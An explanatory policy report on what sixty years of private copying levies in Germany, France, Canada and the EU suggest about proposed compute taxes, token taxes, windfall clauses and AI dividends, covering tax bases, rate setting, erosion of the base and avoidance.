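# What blanket copying levies teach about proposals to redistribute AI windfall gains

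## What is a copying levy, and how does it resemble plans to share AI's gains?

A copying levy is a charge on equipment or blank media that people can use to copy protected works. Levies once covered tape recorders and cassettes, and now cover phones, tablets and memory sticks. A law or an official tariff sets the charge, and manufacturers and importers pay it. The money goes to collecting societies, which divide it among the many rightsholders they act for. These are the authors, performers, producers and publishers who hold rights in a work or a recording. West Germany adopted the first levy law in 1965, and about fifty countries now run a working scheme.

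Some people who expect AI to make a few companies extremely rich want those companies to share the gains widely. Their plans range from a tax on computing power to a regular payment to every citizen, but each requires someone to decide what to charge, how much, and whom to pay. Countries with copying levies have had to settle the same questions for sixty years, and doing so has produced many tariffs and lawsuits.

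### Why Germany charged the machine

Before the tape recorder, private copying hardly affected anyone's income. *Private Copying* (Visser, 2012) points out that people copied texts by hand or on a typewriter and had no equipment for copying music. Copyright laws could therefore include a private copying exception, a legal permission to copy protected works for personal use, as Germany's 1901 act did.

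Tape recorders reached German shops in the early 1950s. Bernt Hugenholtz describes the dispute over them in a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012). In 1950 GEMA, the collecting society for musical works, proposed that every owner of a recorder should buy a licence from it. Two manufacturers, AEG and Loewe Opta, agreed instead to pay GEMA 1% of the production value of each machine, most likely to protect themselves and their customers from lawsuits. Grundig and others refused. They argued that what people did with their recorders at home was their own business, and that the 1901 copyright act allowed copying for personal use anyway.

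GEMA sued, and in 1955 the Federal Supreme Court took its side on the main point. The judges reasoned that the old exception did not cover home taping, because it existed mostly for poor musicians who copied sheet music by hand, and its drafters could not have imagined a household machine that makes near-perfect recordings. The court rejected the objection that nobody could enforce such a right inside private homes, answering that "the existence of a right cannot depend upon the degree of its enforceability". But it only required Grundig to include a notice with its machines warning customers not to infringe.

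The notice changed very little. By the mid-1960s German shops had sold about three million recorders, but only about 5,000 private owners, or one in 600, had taken out GEMA's licence, which cost 10 and later 12 marks a year.

GEMA then asked for an order that would make manufacturers request their wholesalers and retailers to tell GEMA who bought each machine. In 1964 the court refused, because the measure would have been out of all proportion to the citizen's constitutional right to the inviolability of the home. The order would not have worked very well either, since a buyer might use the machine for dictation or resell it, and GEMA would still have needed to find out how people used the machines at home. The judges suggested that if GEMA could find no practical way to collect from users, it might ask the manufacturers for a lump sum per machine, which they could build into the price.

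Parliament took up the idea in the law of September 1965, which allowed home taping and charged makers and importers up to 5% of a recorder's factory price. A 1962 government draft had made recorder owners liable instead, but the judiciary committee expected those claims to be as uncollectable as GEMA's licence fees had been. The committee knew that some buyers only wanted a dictation machine. It applied the charge to their recorders too, because any recorder suitable for taping music would probably be used for that at some point. Collections came to about 4 million marks in the first year and had grown sixfold by 1978.

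The German levy made it unnecessary to know who copied what, which nobody could lawfully find out. Without that information, the levy could be only roughly fair, and most later disputes over levies stem from this.

EU law now gives levies a narrower basis than the German court's idea that authors deserve payment for every use of their work. A 2001 directive lets member states keep a private copying exception if rightsholders receive "fair compensation". In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that states must calculate this compensation from the harm the exception does to rightsholders (Poort, *Copyright Levies*, 2013). The EU court also limits what counts as a private copy. In April 2026 it held that the exception does not cover songs and films that a streaming service stores on a subscriber's device for offline use, because the service keeps control of them (Wolters Kluwer, *Streaming Without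 Copying*, 2026).

### Five stages, and one phone

The designers of any scheme of this kind must make five choices: what to put the charge on (the base), the rate, who pays, who holds the money until it is distributed, and who receives it. A new phone with 128 gigabytes of storage, sold in France in 2026, illustrates all five.

The levy on a phone is based on its storage capacity rather than the number of copies on it. Copie France's current tariff sheet, *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026* (2026), lists a rate of €14 for any new phone above 64 gigabytes, however much more it can store, and €8.40 for a refurbished one. The Dutch rate for a new smartphone is lower, at €5.70, according to Cedar's *Tariffs and devices per January 1st 2026*. The French rate may soon rise. According to Latombe's written question to the French government, *Grille tarifaire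 de la redevance copie privée*, rightsholders want up to €24 per smartphone. Rees (2026), in *Smartphones, PC… la taxe Copie privée pourrait augmenter de 100 millions d'euros*, reported in November that they also want to extend the levy to computers for the first time.

The manufacturer or importer pays the levy when the phone enters the French market. The Commission copie privée, the state-chaired body that sets the rates, accepts that the firm may pass the cost on to the buyer. The money goes first to Copie France, a company that the culture ministry licenses to collect it for all kinds of rightsholder. Latombe, Berta and colleagues (2023), in *Proposition de loi modifiant les modalités de calcul et de décision*, put the 2022 total at nearly €285 million.

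The money is then divided using a distribution key, the rule that turns a pool of money into individual shares. French law first splits the pool between sound, video, text and still images. Within sound, half goes to authors, a quarter to performers and a quarter to producers, according to *Article L311-7 of the French Intellectual Property Code*, as reprinted by French Business Law. The societies must also set aside 25% of their receipts to support culture generally, through new work, live performance, arts education and training, according to Adami's *Règles de répartition* (2024), the rulebook of a performers' society. Each euro assigned to recorded music therefore leaves 37.5 cents for authors and 18.75 cents each for performers and producers, before running costs.

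*Répartition de vos droits* (2025), published by the collecting society CFC, shows that CFC received €2.82 million from Copie France in 2024 for copies of newspapers and magazines. Of this, €706,000 went to the quarter set aside for cultural spending, €63,500 to management fees, and about €51,000 to a reserve. After adding back an old reserve, CFC had €2.04 million to share among press publishers, or 72 cents for each euro it had received.

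### How large the system is

Copying levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026) from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. They raised €1.046 billion in 2018, according to CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study shows potential for better remuneration of rightsholders* (2020). Revenue therefore grew by a little over 1% in six years, well below inflation. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) finds that, adjusted for inflation, revenue is about where it was between 2007 and 2010.

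Meanwhile, the number of countries with a levy has grown. The regional counts that CISAC publishes alongside the study add up to 38 in 2017, 44 in 2020 and 51 in 2026. Of the 51, 31 are in Europe and 13 are in Africa, which had four in 2017. Oceania has none. The counts seem to include only countries where a scheme collects and pays out, a much smaller group than those with a private copying exception. Of the 48 Asian countries and territories in the study, 30 allow private copying without payment, ten have no exception, five have schemes that do not fully operate, and the remaining three are counted. New schemes outside Europe have added little to the total collected, since Europe still supplies the vast majority of the money.

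For most creators, the levy is side income. According to CISAC, authors' societies collect €379 million from it, about 3% of their total.

All these figures come from the people who receive the money. CISAC produced the study with two other international federations of rights organisations and with Thuiskopie, the Dutch levy collector. In its press release, the president of one of those federations praises the report as "a tool to defend creators' revenues". The totals look believable. The French figure of €285 million comes from deputies who wanted to change how France sets its levy, and it would make France a little over a quarter of the world total, which is about right for one of the highest-charging countries in Europe. The judgements based on the totals call for more caution. For example, CISAC's statement that levies cost each consumer between €1.14 and €3.19 a year rests on two model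 households created for the study.

### Where the AI proposals fit

Four proposals come up most often. A compute tax is a tax on the computing power that companies use to train or run AI models. A token tax is a tax on AI use, charged per token, the unit of text or data that a model processes. A windfall clause is an AI company's advance commitment to give away part of any extremely large profits. An AI dividend is a regular payment to members of the public out of AI companies' shares, profits or taxes. It might be paid through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds investments for a population.

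| Scheme | Base | Who sets the rate | Who pays | Who holds the money | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying levy | Copying equipment or blank media | Law or official tariff | Makers and importers, who may pass it on | Collecting societies | Rightsholders |
| Compute tax | Computing power for AI | Legislature | AI developers or data-centre owners | Treasury or a special fund | Open |
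| Token tax | Tokens processed | Legislature | AI providers, who may pass it on | Treasury or a special fund | Open |
| Windfall clause | Profits above a very high threshold | The company, in its pledge | The company | Whatever body the pledge names | Whomever the pledge names |
| AI dividend | Shares, profits or taxes | Open | AI companies or their owners | Public wealth fund or treasury | Members of the public |

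Most of these proposals are only parts of a scheme. The two taxes settle the first three stages but leave the spending to a later decision. The proceeds might be earmarked (reserved for one stated purpose) or go into the general budget. The dividend settles who receives the money but is vague about where it comes from. A government could easily use a token tax to fund a dividend, and that scheme would have all five stages, like a levy. Evidence from levies therefore rarely bears on a whole proposal. For example, a finding about shrinking bases is relevant to the compute tax but has little to do with how anyone pays a dividend.

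### How far the comparison holds

Copying levies and plans to share AI's gains are most alike in what they would charge for. A copying levy is based on storage capacity because nobody can observe the copying itself. A charge on computing power or tokens would similarly serve as a proxy for AI's gains, which are hard to add up because they are spread over AI companies, their suppliers and their customers. A proxy can become a poor measure of what it represents. This can happen to a compute tax for the same reasons that it happens to a levy on blank discs, so the inference from one to the other is fairly strong here.

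The resemblance is weaker for a windfall clause, because profit is close to the gain itself, at least as accountants report it. Copying levies also needed a stand-in more than AI taxes do. GEMA had no lawful way to observe home taping, whereas a finance ministry that dislikes compute as a tax base can tax profits instead, which it already knows how to do, however imperfectly.

The recipients are also alike in that they cannot bargain individually. A composer could not bill three million households, and a member of the public cannot negotiate a share of an AI company's revenue, so somebody has to act for them. But the composers were organised long before the levy existed. GEMA had spent over a decade in court, and the rightsholders' societies already had a joint agency ready to collect. The general public has no equivalent organisation, only a vote and a tax office. Evidence on how go-betweens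 behave therefore applies better to AI plans that would set up a special body to hold the money than to plans that would use ordinary taxes and benefits.

The two kinds of scheme differ in purpose. A levy compensates for harm, so in the EU an importer can argue in court that the rate exceeds the damage, or that there is no damage. A tax meant to share gains has no such ceiling, and its rate is whatever a legislature thinks fair and can pass. Decades of dispute over how to measure the harm from private copying are therefore of little relevance to a compute tax, unless its sponsors present it as compensation for some injury. Evidence on whether buyers end up paying, or what a scheme costs to run, is more relevant because those questions do not depend on the scheme's purpose.

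The line between the two purposes is not very sharp in practice. German judges argued in 1955 for payment for every use, which is closer to a share in the gains than EU law now allows. A charge that a legislature calls compensation may also turn out to be a tax. Hugenholtz recounts in Sherman and Wiseman that Australia enacted a levy on blank tapes in the late 1980s and lost it in 1993, when it was found to be an unconstitutional tax.

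A bigger difference is who receives the money. Levy money belongs to a class of people defined by their works, so the societies must work out whose works people copied, which nobody knows. An equal dividend needs only a list of residents. Evidence about distribution keys, the formulas for dividing the money, is therefore about the most direct available for an AI levy that would pay creators, but it has little bearing on an equal dividend. It would bear on an unequal one, because a payment weighted by region, or by who has lost work to AI, also needs a key, and people will fight over it.

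Levies also raise far less than a national dividend would require. Shared equally among the world's eight billion people, all the levies collected in 2024 would come to about 13 cents each. A dividend of just €100 a year for each of the EU's 450 million or so residents would cost €45 billion, more than forty times the levy total. A large AI scheme would probably spend a smaller share of its money on administration than levies do, because some running costs are fixed. But avoidance and lobbying would probably be worse, because the incentive for both grows with the sum at stake. A €14 charge on a phone is unlikely to decide where anyone builds a factory, whereas a tax big enough to fund a national dividend could well decide where companies put their data centres. Levies have always been too small to show what payments on that scale would do to wages, prices or public budgets.

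## Can a tax on equipment or use keep its base as technology changes?

A levy on blank cassettes raises money only while people buy blank cassettes. Most of the copying levies that still raise substantial revenue get it from products that did not exist when the law passed. The levies that could not be extended to newer products now raise almost nothing.

*Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (Kretschmer, 2011) traces how quickly the base can grow and shrink. Levy revenue across the EU rose from €172.6 million in 2001 to €567.8 million in 2004, after the 2001 directive made compensation a condition of having a private copying exception. It stayed above €500 million until 2008 and then fell by a fifth in one year, to €414.9 million. Kretschmer says it fell because blank tapes, CDs and DVDs were disappearing from shops and manufacturers were contesting the levies on newer products. In 2010,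 collecting societies in nine countries were claiming about €192 million for mobile phones, nearly half of what all EU levies had raised the year before, and nobody knew whether the manufacturers would ever have to pay it.

According to CISAC, worldwide revenue from copying levies has barely changed since 2007 after inflation, apart from a peak in 2016, when settlements brought in extra money. But the products that generate this revenue have changed almost completely.

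### Discs in Canada, phones in France

Canada's levy applies to any blank "audio recording medium", defined as a kind that individual consumers ordinarily use to copy music. In 2004 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the levy does not apply to music players with built-in memory. The levy now covers only recordable CDs, and CISAC cites the 2004 judgment as the reason it still excludes modern devices.

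The Copyright Board of Canada's November decision, *CPCC* (2025), renewed the levy for 2025 to 2027 and kept the rate at 29 Canadian cents a disc. An expert for the collecting body estimated that Canadians bought 1.438 million blank CDs in 2024 and projected sales of 1.001 million in 2027. At that rate, the levy would raise about $417,000 on the 2024 sales, or one cent per Canadian, and about $290,000 on the 2027 sales.

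Old products pass the test that excludes new devices very easily. The Board takes "ordinarily used" to cover any use that is more than negligible, and a survey found that people put music on 29% of the blank CDs they record. The collecting body had predicted that Canadians would copy 221.3 million tracks onto CDs in 2024, but the estimate from the survey was 158.4 million. The Board called the evidence "not strong" but renewed the levy. A product can therefore remain in the base for years when hardly anyone buys it, even though phones, which nearly everyone has, are excluded.

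The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 has a similar problem. It covers certain digital audio recorders and their media, but not computers or most portable music players. CISAC cites it as an example of a law that was written around the technology of its day and needs a new statute to update it. Japan is another example, and its revenue is falling sharply. CISAC estimates that Japan could collect €212.7 million a year by charging €4 to €5 on each phone, computer and tablet. The estimate comes from an advocate, but it gives some idea of how much a tax's base can shrink without anyone repealing the tax.

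France avoided this because its law covers recording media in general and leaves a standing commission to decide which products count. *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée* (Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues, 2022) describes how the list grew. Until 2001 the commission charged only audio and video cassettes. It then added digital media such as CDs, DVDs and USB sticks, and in 2011 it added phones. In 2017 the levy applied for the first time to something other than a physical product, a service that records television programmes remotely. Refurbished phones and tablets were added in 2021. Revenue tripled between 2001 and 2021.

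France's private copying levy now covers about twenty families of products, but most of them are no longer sold, according to the Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 11 décembre 2025* (2025). Smartphones supply about 75% of the levy's revenue and tablets another 10 to 12%.

Germany also charges computers. ZPÜ's *Transparenzbericht 2024*, the annual report of the German collecting societies' joint agency, shows levy income of €182.1 million for the year. Phones brought in €73.5 million, computers and disc burners €57.6 million, and tablets €29.1 million. Blank discs, memory cards, USB sticks and similar media brought in €6.3 million. If Germany, like Canada, had not extended its levy beyond blank media, it would collect less than a twentieth of what it collects now.

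Device makers dislike this way of keeping a levy going. Their European trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, complains in *The case for copyright levies reform* (2024) that levies began with equipment meant for copying and spread to products that are merely able to make copies, including game consoles in some countries. The complaint is accurate, because levies survived by being extended to general-purpose machines, and each extension weakened the link between paying the levy and copying anything.

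Even a flexible base can shrink when nearly everyone already owns the product. In France, 98% of people aged 12 and over have a mobile phone (Adami 2026). Sales of new phones there fell by 20% between 2016 and 2020, and the number on which Copie France billed the levy fell by 18%. French collections peaked at €317 million in 2017 and are now about €250 million a year. In Germany, ZPÜ's income also fell, from €278.2 million in 2022 to €205.0 million in 2023 and €182.1 million in 2024, although back payments for earlier years inflated the 2023 figure.

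The obvious remedy is to extend the levy to another product, but this is slow. The French commission had a survey of copying on computers by September 2021, but a levy on them was still under discussion when Adami published its annual report in July 2026. Adami, which would receive part of the money, points out that performers get nothing from such changes until the commission adopts them.

Another weakness of a flat charge per device is that its revenue depends only on the number sold, and inflation erodes the value of that revenue. According to gfu's *Home Electronic Market Index* (2026), Germans bought 5.0% fewer smartphones in 2025 than in 2024 but paid 2.1% more for each, so spending on them fell by only 3.0%. Germany had a flat rate of €6.25 per new phone in 2022, less than 1% of the average price in 2025. Revenue from a percentage of the price would have held up slightly better. The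 difference is small for phones because their prices change slowly, but it is enormous for tokens, whose prices change quickly.

### When people keep the phone but stop copying

A levy can also lose its justification within a few years, even if it keeps its base. In GEMA's (2023) figures on how Germans copy with phones and tablets, traditional kinds of copying fell from about 66% of the total in 2015 to 16% in 2021. Over the same period, saving works offline in streaming services and recording streams rose from about 8% to 42%.

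The EU Court of Justice dealt with part of that growing category on 16 April 2026, in case C-496/24. Two Dutch levy bodies wanted HP and Dell to pay for offline streaming copies. A district court in The Hague ruled for the levy bodies, the court of appeal ruled for the manufacturers, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU court how to read the directive.

When a Spotify subscriber saves a playlist for a flight, the app stores encrypted files in a part of the phone's memory that the subscriber cannot open. The files play only inside the app, and the service can delete them when the subscription ends. EU copyright law distinguishes between copying a work and making it available to the public, and the private copying exception covers only copying. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court held that offline files fall outside the exception because they make works available to the public, since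 any subscriber can reach the work at a time and place of their choosing.

The court also gave a fallback argument, in case the Dutch judges decide that the files are copies after all. A person must make a private copy, or have it made for them, and then control it. Here the service holds the source, makes the file and locks it. Golunova (2026), in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*, adds that the licence fee may depend partly on how often subscribers play the offline copy. The court regarded such payments as part of the ordinary business of selling access to music and films. The levy is meant to compensate rightsholders for harm they cannot prevent, and here they can refuse the licence or ask for more money.

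This judgment does not remove any phones from the levy base. But many countries set their rates using surveys of what people copy, and those surveys will record much less copying if they leave out offline streaming files. Alaoui and colleagues had already recommended in 2022 that France explicitly exclude these files. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the reasoning could also apply to television set-top boxes, which carry a levy in some countries even though the supplier controls the recordings. The dispute has gone back to the Dutch Supreme Court, and one levy body told Courthouse News that it was too early to comment on the consequences.

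It would be rash to conclude that levies are about to end, since a well-known study made a similar argument in 2003, according to Wolters Kluwer. Other rulings have widened the private copying exception. The EU court has held that a copy a person stores in the cloud can be a private copy, though countries need not charge the cloud company for it. The Netherlands instead adds a surcharge for cloud use to the levy on phones, computers and tablets.

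The danger with copying levies is that people keep buying the equipment after they stop using it to copy. An AI tax could have the opposite problem if its base shrinks while the gains from AI grow.

### How a compute tax would work

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. To measure a training run, an inspector would multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the running time. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for thirty days, perform about 10²⁵ operations. A tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations would cost the developer roughly $10 million.

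The simplest way to collect such a tax is through the owner of the data centre. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. They could report these figures to the tax authority, which could check them against a register of advanced chips or the site's electricity bills. Regulators have some experience with measuring computing in floating-point operations (FLOPs), since the EU's AI Act uses the number performed in training as a rough measure of a model's capability and risk. Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens but accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit.

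The main objection to a compute tax is that the amount of computing needed for a given result keeps falling. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, argue that such a tax discourages the training that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training grows more efficient. Irwin and colleagues give a similar example about running models. Suppose a company's model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If the company finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the computing, the tax halves even though the customer gets the same website.

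This is clearly right about any single task, but total revenue need not fall. The tax base is the amount of AI work multiplied by the computing each unit of work requires. If efficiency improves fourfold in a year and the amount of work grows threefold, the base shrinks by a quarter. If the work grows sixfold, the base grows by half. Developers may also spend the savings on bigger models. The risk Gordon and Patel identify is real, but a decline is not certain. Revenue would depend on both efficiency and the amount of work, which change quickly, and a finance ministry could not forecast either very well.

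The legislature would also have to keep the unit up to date. Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, and a step with 4-bit numbers takes much less chip time and energy than one with 16-bit numbers. If the law counts both as one FLOP, it penalises developers who use 4-bit numbers. If it counts only 16-bit steps, developers will switch to 4-bit ones to avoid the tax. Developers could also avoid a tax on training alone by training less and having the model do more computing each time someone uses it. Each of these problems resembles the one Canada had when music moved from discs to players.

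### How a token tax would work

A token tax is based on use, so it would also cover models whose training finished long ago. In the version Irwin and colleagues propose for study, the government would add a percentage to the provider's bill. If the customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the provider would owe 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, even if the model runs in a data centre elsewhere. It would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. AI companies below some revenue threshold would also be exempt. Rates would vary between families of models and between languages, because the same sentence can be split into quite different numbers of tokens.

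To enforce a token tax, Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to act as a go-between. It would first try to verify the token count from outside by comparing the provider's reports with its own logs. If that failed, it would charge a "norm" amount based on the average number of tokens that such a model uses, an idea borrowed from Norway, which has used norm-based taxes against evasion. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the inside of the model. Irwin and colleagues say that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would depend on the third, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets. The go-between may also belong to the company it is supposed to check. In that case, they would put the same duties on the combined company, which would then be checking itself.

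Tom Steyer proposed a simpler version while running for governor of California. He wanted to charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process and pay the proceeds into a public wealth fund, but he gave no exact rate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If the unit is a token, the rate matters a great deal. A hundredth of a cent per token comes to $100 per million tokens, ten times the price of a model that sells at $10 per million. A 10% tax on that model would be a ten-thousandth of a cent per token.

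Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Government that the tax would fall on large-scale corporate use and not on consumers. Irwin and colleagues would tax the final consumer and spare sales between businesses, so the two "token taxes" would have bases that hardly overlap. Either tax would require someone to separate business use from personal use, which levy collectors have found hard. French businesses can buy phones free of the levy or claim it back, but Alaoui and colleagues estimate that these arrangements covered only about 7% of the phones sold to business customers in 2021.

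A bill in the US House of Representatives from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee is more specific. Major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise if unemployment climbed above 5%. The bill was new when Osmonbekov reported it on 1 September 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

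The two-part base makes sense as a guard against avoidance. For ordinary sales, 3% of revenue is more than 2% of the tokens' value, so the revenue part applies. The token part applies only when revenue is less than two thirds of what the tokens are worth. This could happen if a company gave tokens away with another product, as long as the law values tokens at roughly their market price.

### What falling prices do to a fixed tax

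Suppose a country's residents buy 1,000 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, and the government charges a fixed tax of $1 per million. Over several years, the price falls tenfold and use rises twentyfold. The table compares the fixed tax with a tax of 10% of the price, which is also $1 per million at first.

| | At the start, either tax | Later, fixed $1 per million | Later, 10% of the price |
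|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, before tax | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Tokens sold | 1,000 trillion | 20,000 trillion | 20,000 trillion |
| Sales, before tax | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Tax per million tokens | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Tax as a share of the price | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Tax revenue | $1 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The fixed tax has not eroded. Its revenue has risen twentyfold, but only because its effective rate has risen from 10% to 100% without a vote.

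In practice revenue would grow less than that, because the fixed tax limits how far the buyer's price falls. If sellers pass on the whole tax, the price drops from $11 to $2, a factor of 5.5 rather than ten. Suppose also that use grows only because the price falls. A twentyfold increase in use for a tenfold price cut then means that each 1% drop in price raises use by about 1.3%. At that rate, use under the fixed tax grows only about ninefold and revenue reaches about $9 billion. That is still far more than the $2 billion from the percentage tax, but the country uses less than half as much AI as it would under the percentage tax.

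A legislature could prevent this by continuing to lower the fixed rate, if it acted in time, but the French experience is not very encouraging. Alaoui and colleagues found in 2022 that the French commission had not updated its method of calculating rates for ten years, and the phone market is much more stable than the market for tokens.

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues describe is a percentage of the bill, so it falls if competition turns cheaper computing into a lower bill. They argue that a token tax is steadier than a FLOP tax because the 1,000 tokens for the website yield the same tax even after the computing behind them halves. That is true of a fixed amount per token, but it is true of their percentage tax only if the bill stays the same.

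A percentage is still the better design, since it cannot drift into a prohibitive rate and needs no adjustment for inflation. It also makes much of the proposed auditing unnecessary, because the tax authority needs to know what the customer paid, not how many tokens the model produced. However, it captures only part of the gains. In the example, AI use grows twentyfold but tax revenue only doubles, since most of the benefit goes to users through lower prices. A percentage also works poorly where AI has no separate price, as with a free chatbot funded by advertising or an office software subscription that includes AI.

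### Three ways around a token tax

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a US think tank, doubts that anyone can define a token for tax purposes. He told Bloomberg Government that in a digital world tokens can be divided and rearranged in endless ways, and that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble". A fixed tax per token is open to this objection. Providers control the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and could design one that cuts the same text into fewer, longer pieces. Irwin and colleagues aren't worried by this because it would encourage efficient tokenizers, but a tax that rewards companies for shrinking its base is not a very good one. They are more concerned about cheating, which includes reporting a false count, secretly substituting a cheaper model, and hiding the tokens that a model uses for reasoning before it answers.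 Their remedies are norm rates, hidden statistical marks in the text (watermarks) that reveal the count, and secure hardware that confirms it. If the tax is a percentage of the bill instead, the definition of a token hardly matters, and the only cheating left is ordinary under-reporting of sales.

Running the model abroad is a better way to avoid a compute tax than a token tax, because a developer can train in whichever country charges least. A token tax is charged where the customer is, as value-added tax is for many online services, so moving the data centre doesn't avoid it. This seems to work for consumers and for firms that buy directly. A multinational could still buy its tokens through a subsidiary in another country and share them internally, which is why the affiliate provision in the House bill matters. It would also be hard to collect the tax from small foreign sellers. France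 has this problem with its levy, where online marketplaces increase competition from sellers who avoid paying.

The larger obstacle abroad may be diplomatic. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and could do the same to countries that tax tokens. They suggest that a group of countries act together, and note that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But those laws mainly regulate how companies behave. A tax that takes money from American companies is closer to the digital services taxes, which have drawn serious threats.

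Locally run models are the hardest case. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without buying tokens, so there is no seller's bill or cloud company's log. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their plan. They propose monitoring the hardware, with an international register of advanced chips and with secure components that report how a company uses them. That might work for large companies with their own server rooms, but it is much less plausible for a model that runs on a laptop. Inspecting people's laptops would also raise the same objection that the German court made in 1964 to tracing tape recorders.

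Governments could respond as Germany did in 1965 and tax the equipment. A levy on AI chips at the point of sale would cover local use without monitoring anyone. However, people who bought the chips for games or weather forecasting would also pay it. The levy would also have the same weakness as the compute tax, since each new model may do more with the same chip.

How much these problems matter depends on the tax rate. Few companies would buy and maintain their own servers to avoid a tax of 2% or 3% of their bill, but many would do so to avoid one as large as the bill itself, as the fixed tax in the example eventually becomes. Escape and drift therefore reinforce each other, and setting the tax at a low percentage of the bill limits both.

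### Would profits or shares age better?

A tax on profits needs no technical unit, because it is calculated the same way whether a company earned its money from tokens, robots or something not yet invented. Holtz-Eakin makes this case for existing taxes in general, arguing that people will still have income and spend it, so governments can tax both income and spending. Gordon and Patel favour taxing income from capital more effectively, since much of the gains from AI will probably go to capital. They add that a tax on true windfall profits would not discourage people from using AI.

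Profits are a weak tax base because companies have some choice over where and when they appear. Irwin and colleagues cite moving ownership of patents, software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, which suits AI companies well. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already fails with large multinationals. A company that keeps spending on new models and data centres may also report no profit for years. Gordon and Patel concede that windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system and that real revenue may be a long way off. Competition could also push prices down to cost. Profits would then be small however much AI people used, and a tax on them would raise little when users were gaining most.

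Collecting the tax in shares avoids some of the problems of taxing equipment or use. Bearer-Friend suggests that AI companies pay their tax in stock, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax that would give Americans shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A government that owns shares does not have to measure computing power or argue over tokens every year. The shares are also worth more today if investors expect large profits, even if the company reports a loss.

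But a list of companies can become outdated, just as a list of recording media can. The three companies in the Sanders proposal may not earn the most from AI in 2040. The gains may go to chip makers, companies that run free models on their own servers, or firms that do not exist yet. A fund could guard against this by holding shares across the whole stock market, though for the same money it would then own much less of any one AI company.

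## How is the rate set, and who ends up paying?

When EU countries set the rate of a levy, they must follow a 2010 ruling that bases fair compensation on the harm the private copying exception does. The case, C-467/08, involved Padawan, a Spanish company that sold blank discs and music players and was resisting a claim from the collecting society SGAE. In the passages that Poort quotes, the court also required a link between the levy and the "deemed use" of the equipment for private copying. A country may therefore presume that a household copies music onto its blank discs, but it may not charge for discs that a business buys for its own records. Kretschmer noted in 2011 that Spanish societies might have to return some of the money they had collected.

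### Why the harm is hard to measure

In an ordinary copyright case, harm usually means the licence fee the owner could have charged. Kretschmer points out that this measure is circular for private copying. If the law allows a copy, nobody needs a licence, so the owner has lost no fee. Economists count lost sales instead. Oxera's *Is there a case for copyright levies* (2011), which Nokia paid for, argues that a copy does harm only if it replaces a purchase, and that this probably happened more often in the days of cassettes.

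Even a copy that replaces a purchase may cost the seller nothing. Poort describes a 1985 study by the economist Stan Liebowitz, which found that photocopying had not harmed journal publishers. A journal was worth more to a library because readers could copy from it, and publishers charged libraries more than individuals. Liebowitz called this indirect appropriability, meaning that the seller collects the value of the copies through the price of the original.

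Suppose three people would each pay €8 for an album. Without copying, the record label sells three albums and takes €24. If two of the three are friends, they might buy one album together and copy it. They would pay up to €16 for it, so the label could still take €24 by charging them €16 and the third person €8. But a record shop can't tell which customers will share a copy, so it has to charge everyone the same price. The label sells two albums at €8 or one at €16. Either way it takes €16, which is €8 less than it would without copying.

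Poort concludes that copies for the buyer's own use, such as a second disc for the car, may do no harm, because people who expect to make them will pay a little more for the original. Copies for friends and family may well do harm. The argument also fails for copying that nobody foresaw, since people who bought CDs in the 1980s did not pay extra to be able to load them onto a music player twenty years later.

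According to Poort, the surveys behind most tariffs typically ask people how many copies they make and how many of those works they would otherwise have bought, but leave out how copying affects the price people will pay for an original. Kretschmer cites a Canadian survey that conducted 12,011 telephone interviews in the year to June 2007. It found that the average portable player held 497 tracks, 96% of them copies, and that Canadians had made 1.63 billion copies of tracks that year. Kretschmer regards these data as reliable, but they do not show how many of the copies replaced a purchase or how many led to one.

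The rate depends heavily on the share of copies that replace a purchase. If a phone owner makes 100 copies, 5% of them replace a purchase, and each lost sale would have earned rightsholders 80 cents, the harm is €4 per phone. If the share is 2%, the harm is €1.60. The share is hard to estimate because few people can say confidently what they would have bought if they couldn't copy.

António Vitorino, the European Commission's mediator between the two sides, proposed in 2013 to measure the value consumers attach to their extra copies. Poort objects that this confuses consumers' gain with rightsholders' loss. Poort also sees a problem in the *Padawan* rule, which refers to the harm done by the exception, not by the copying. People copied at home before the law allowed it and would continue if the law stopped allowing it, so a court that took the wording literally could award rightsholders almost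 nothing.

### The tariffs that resulted

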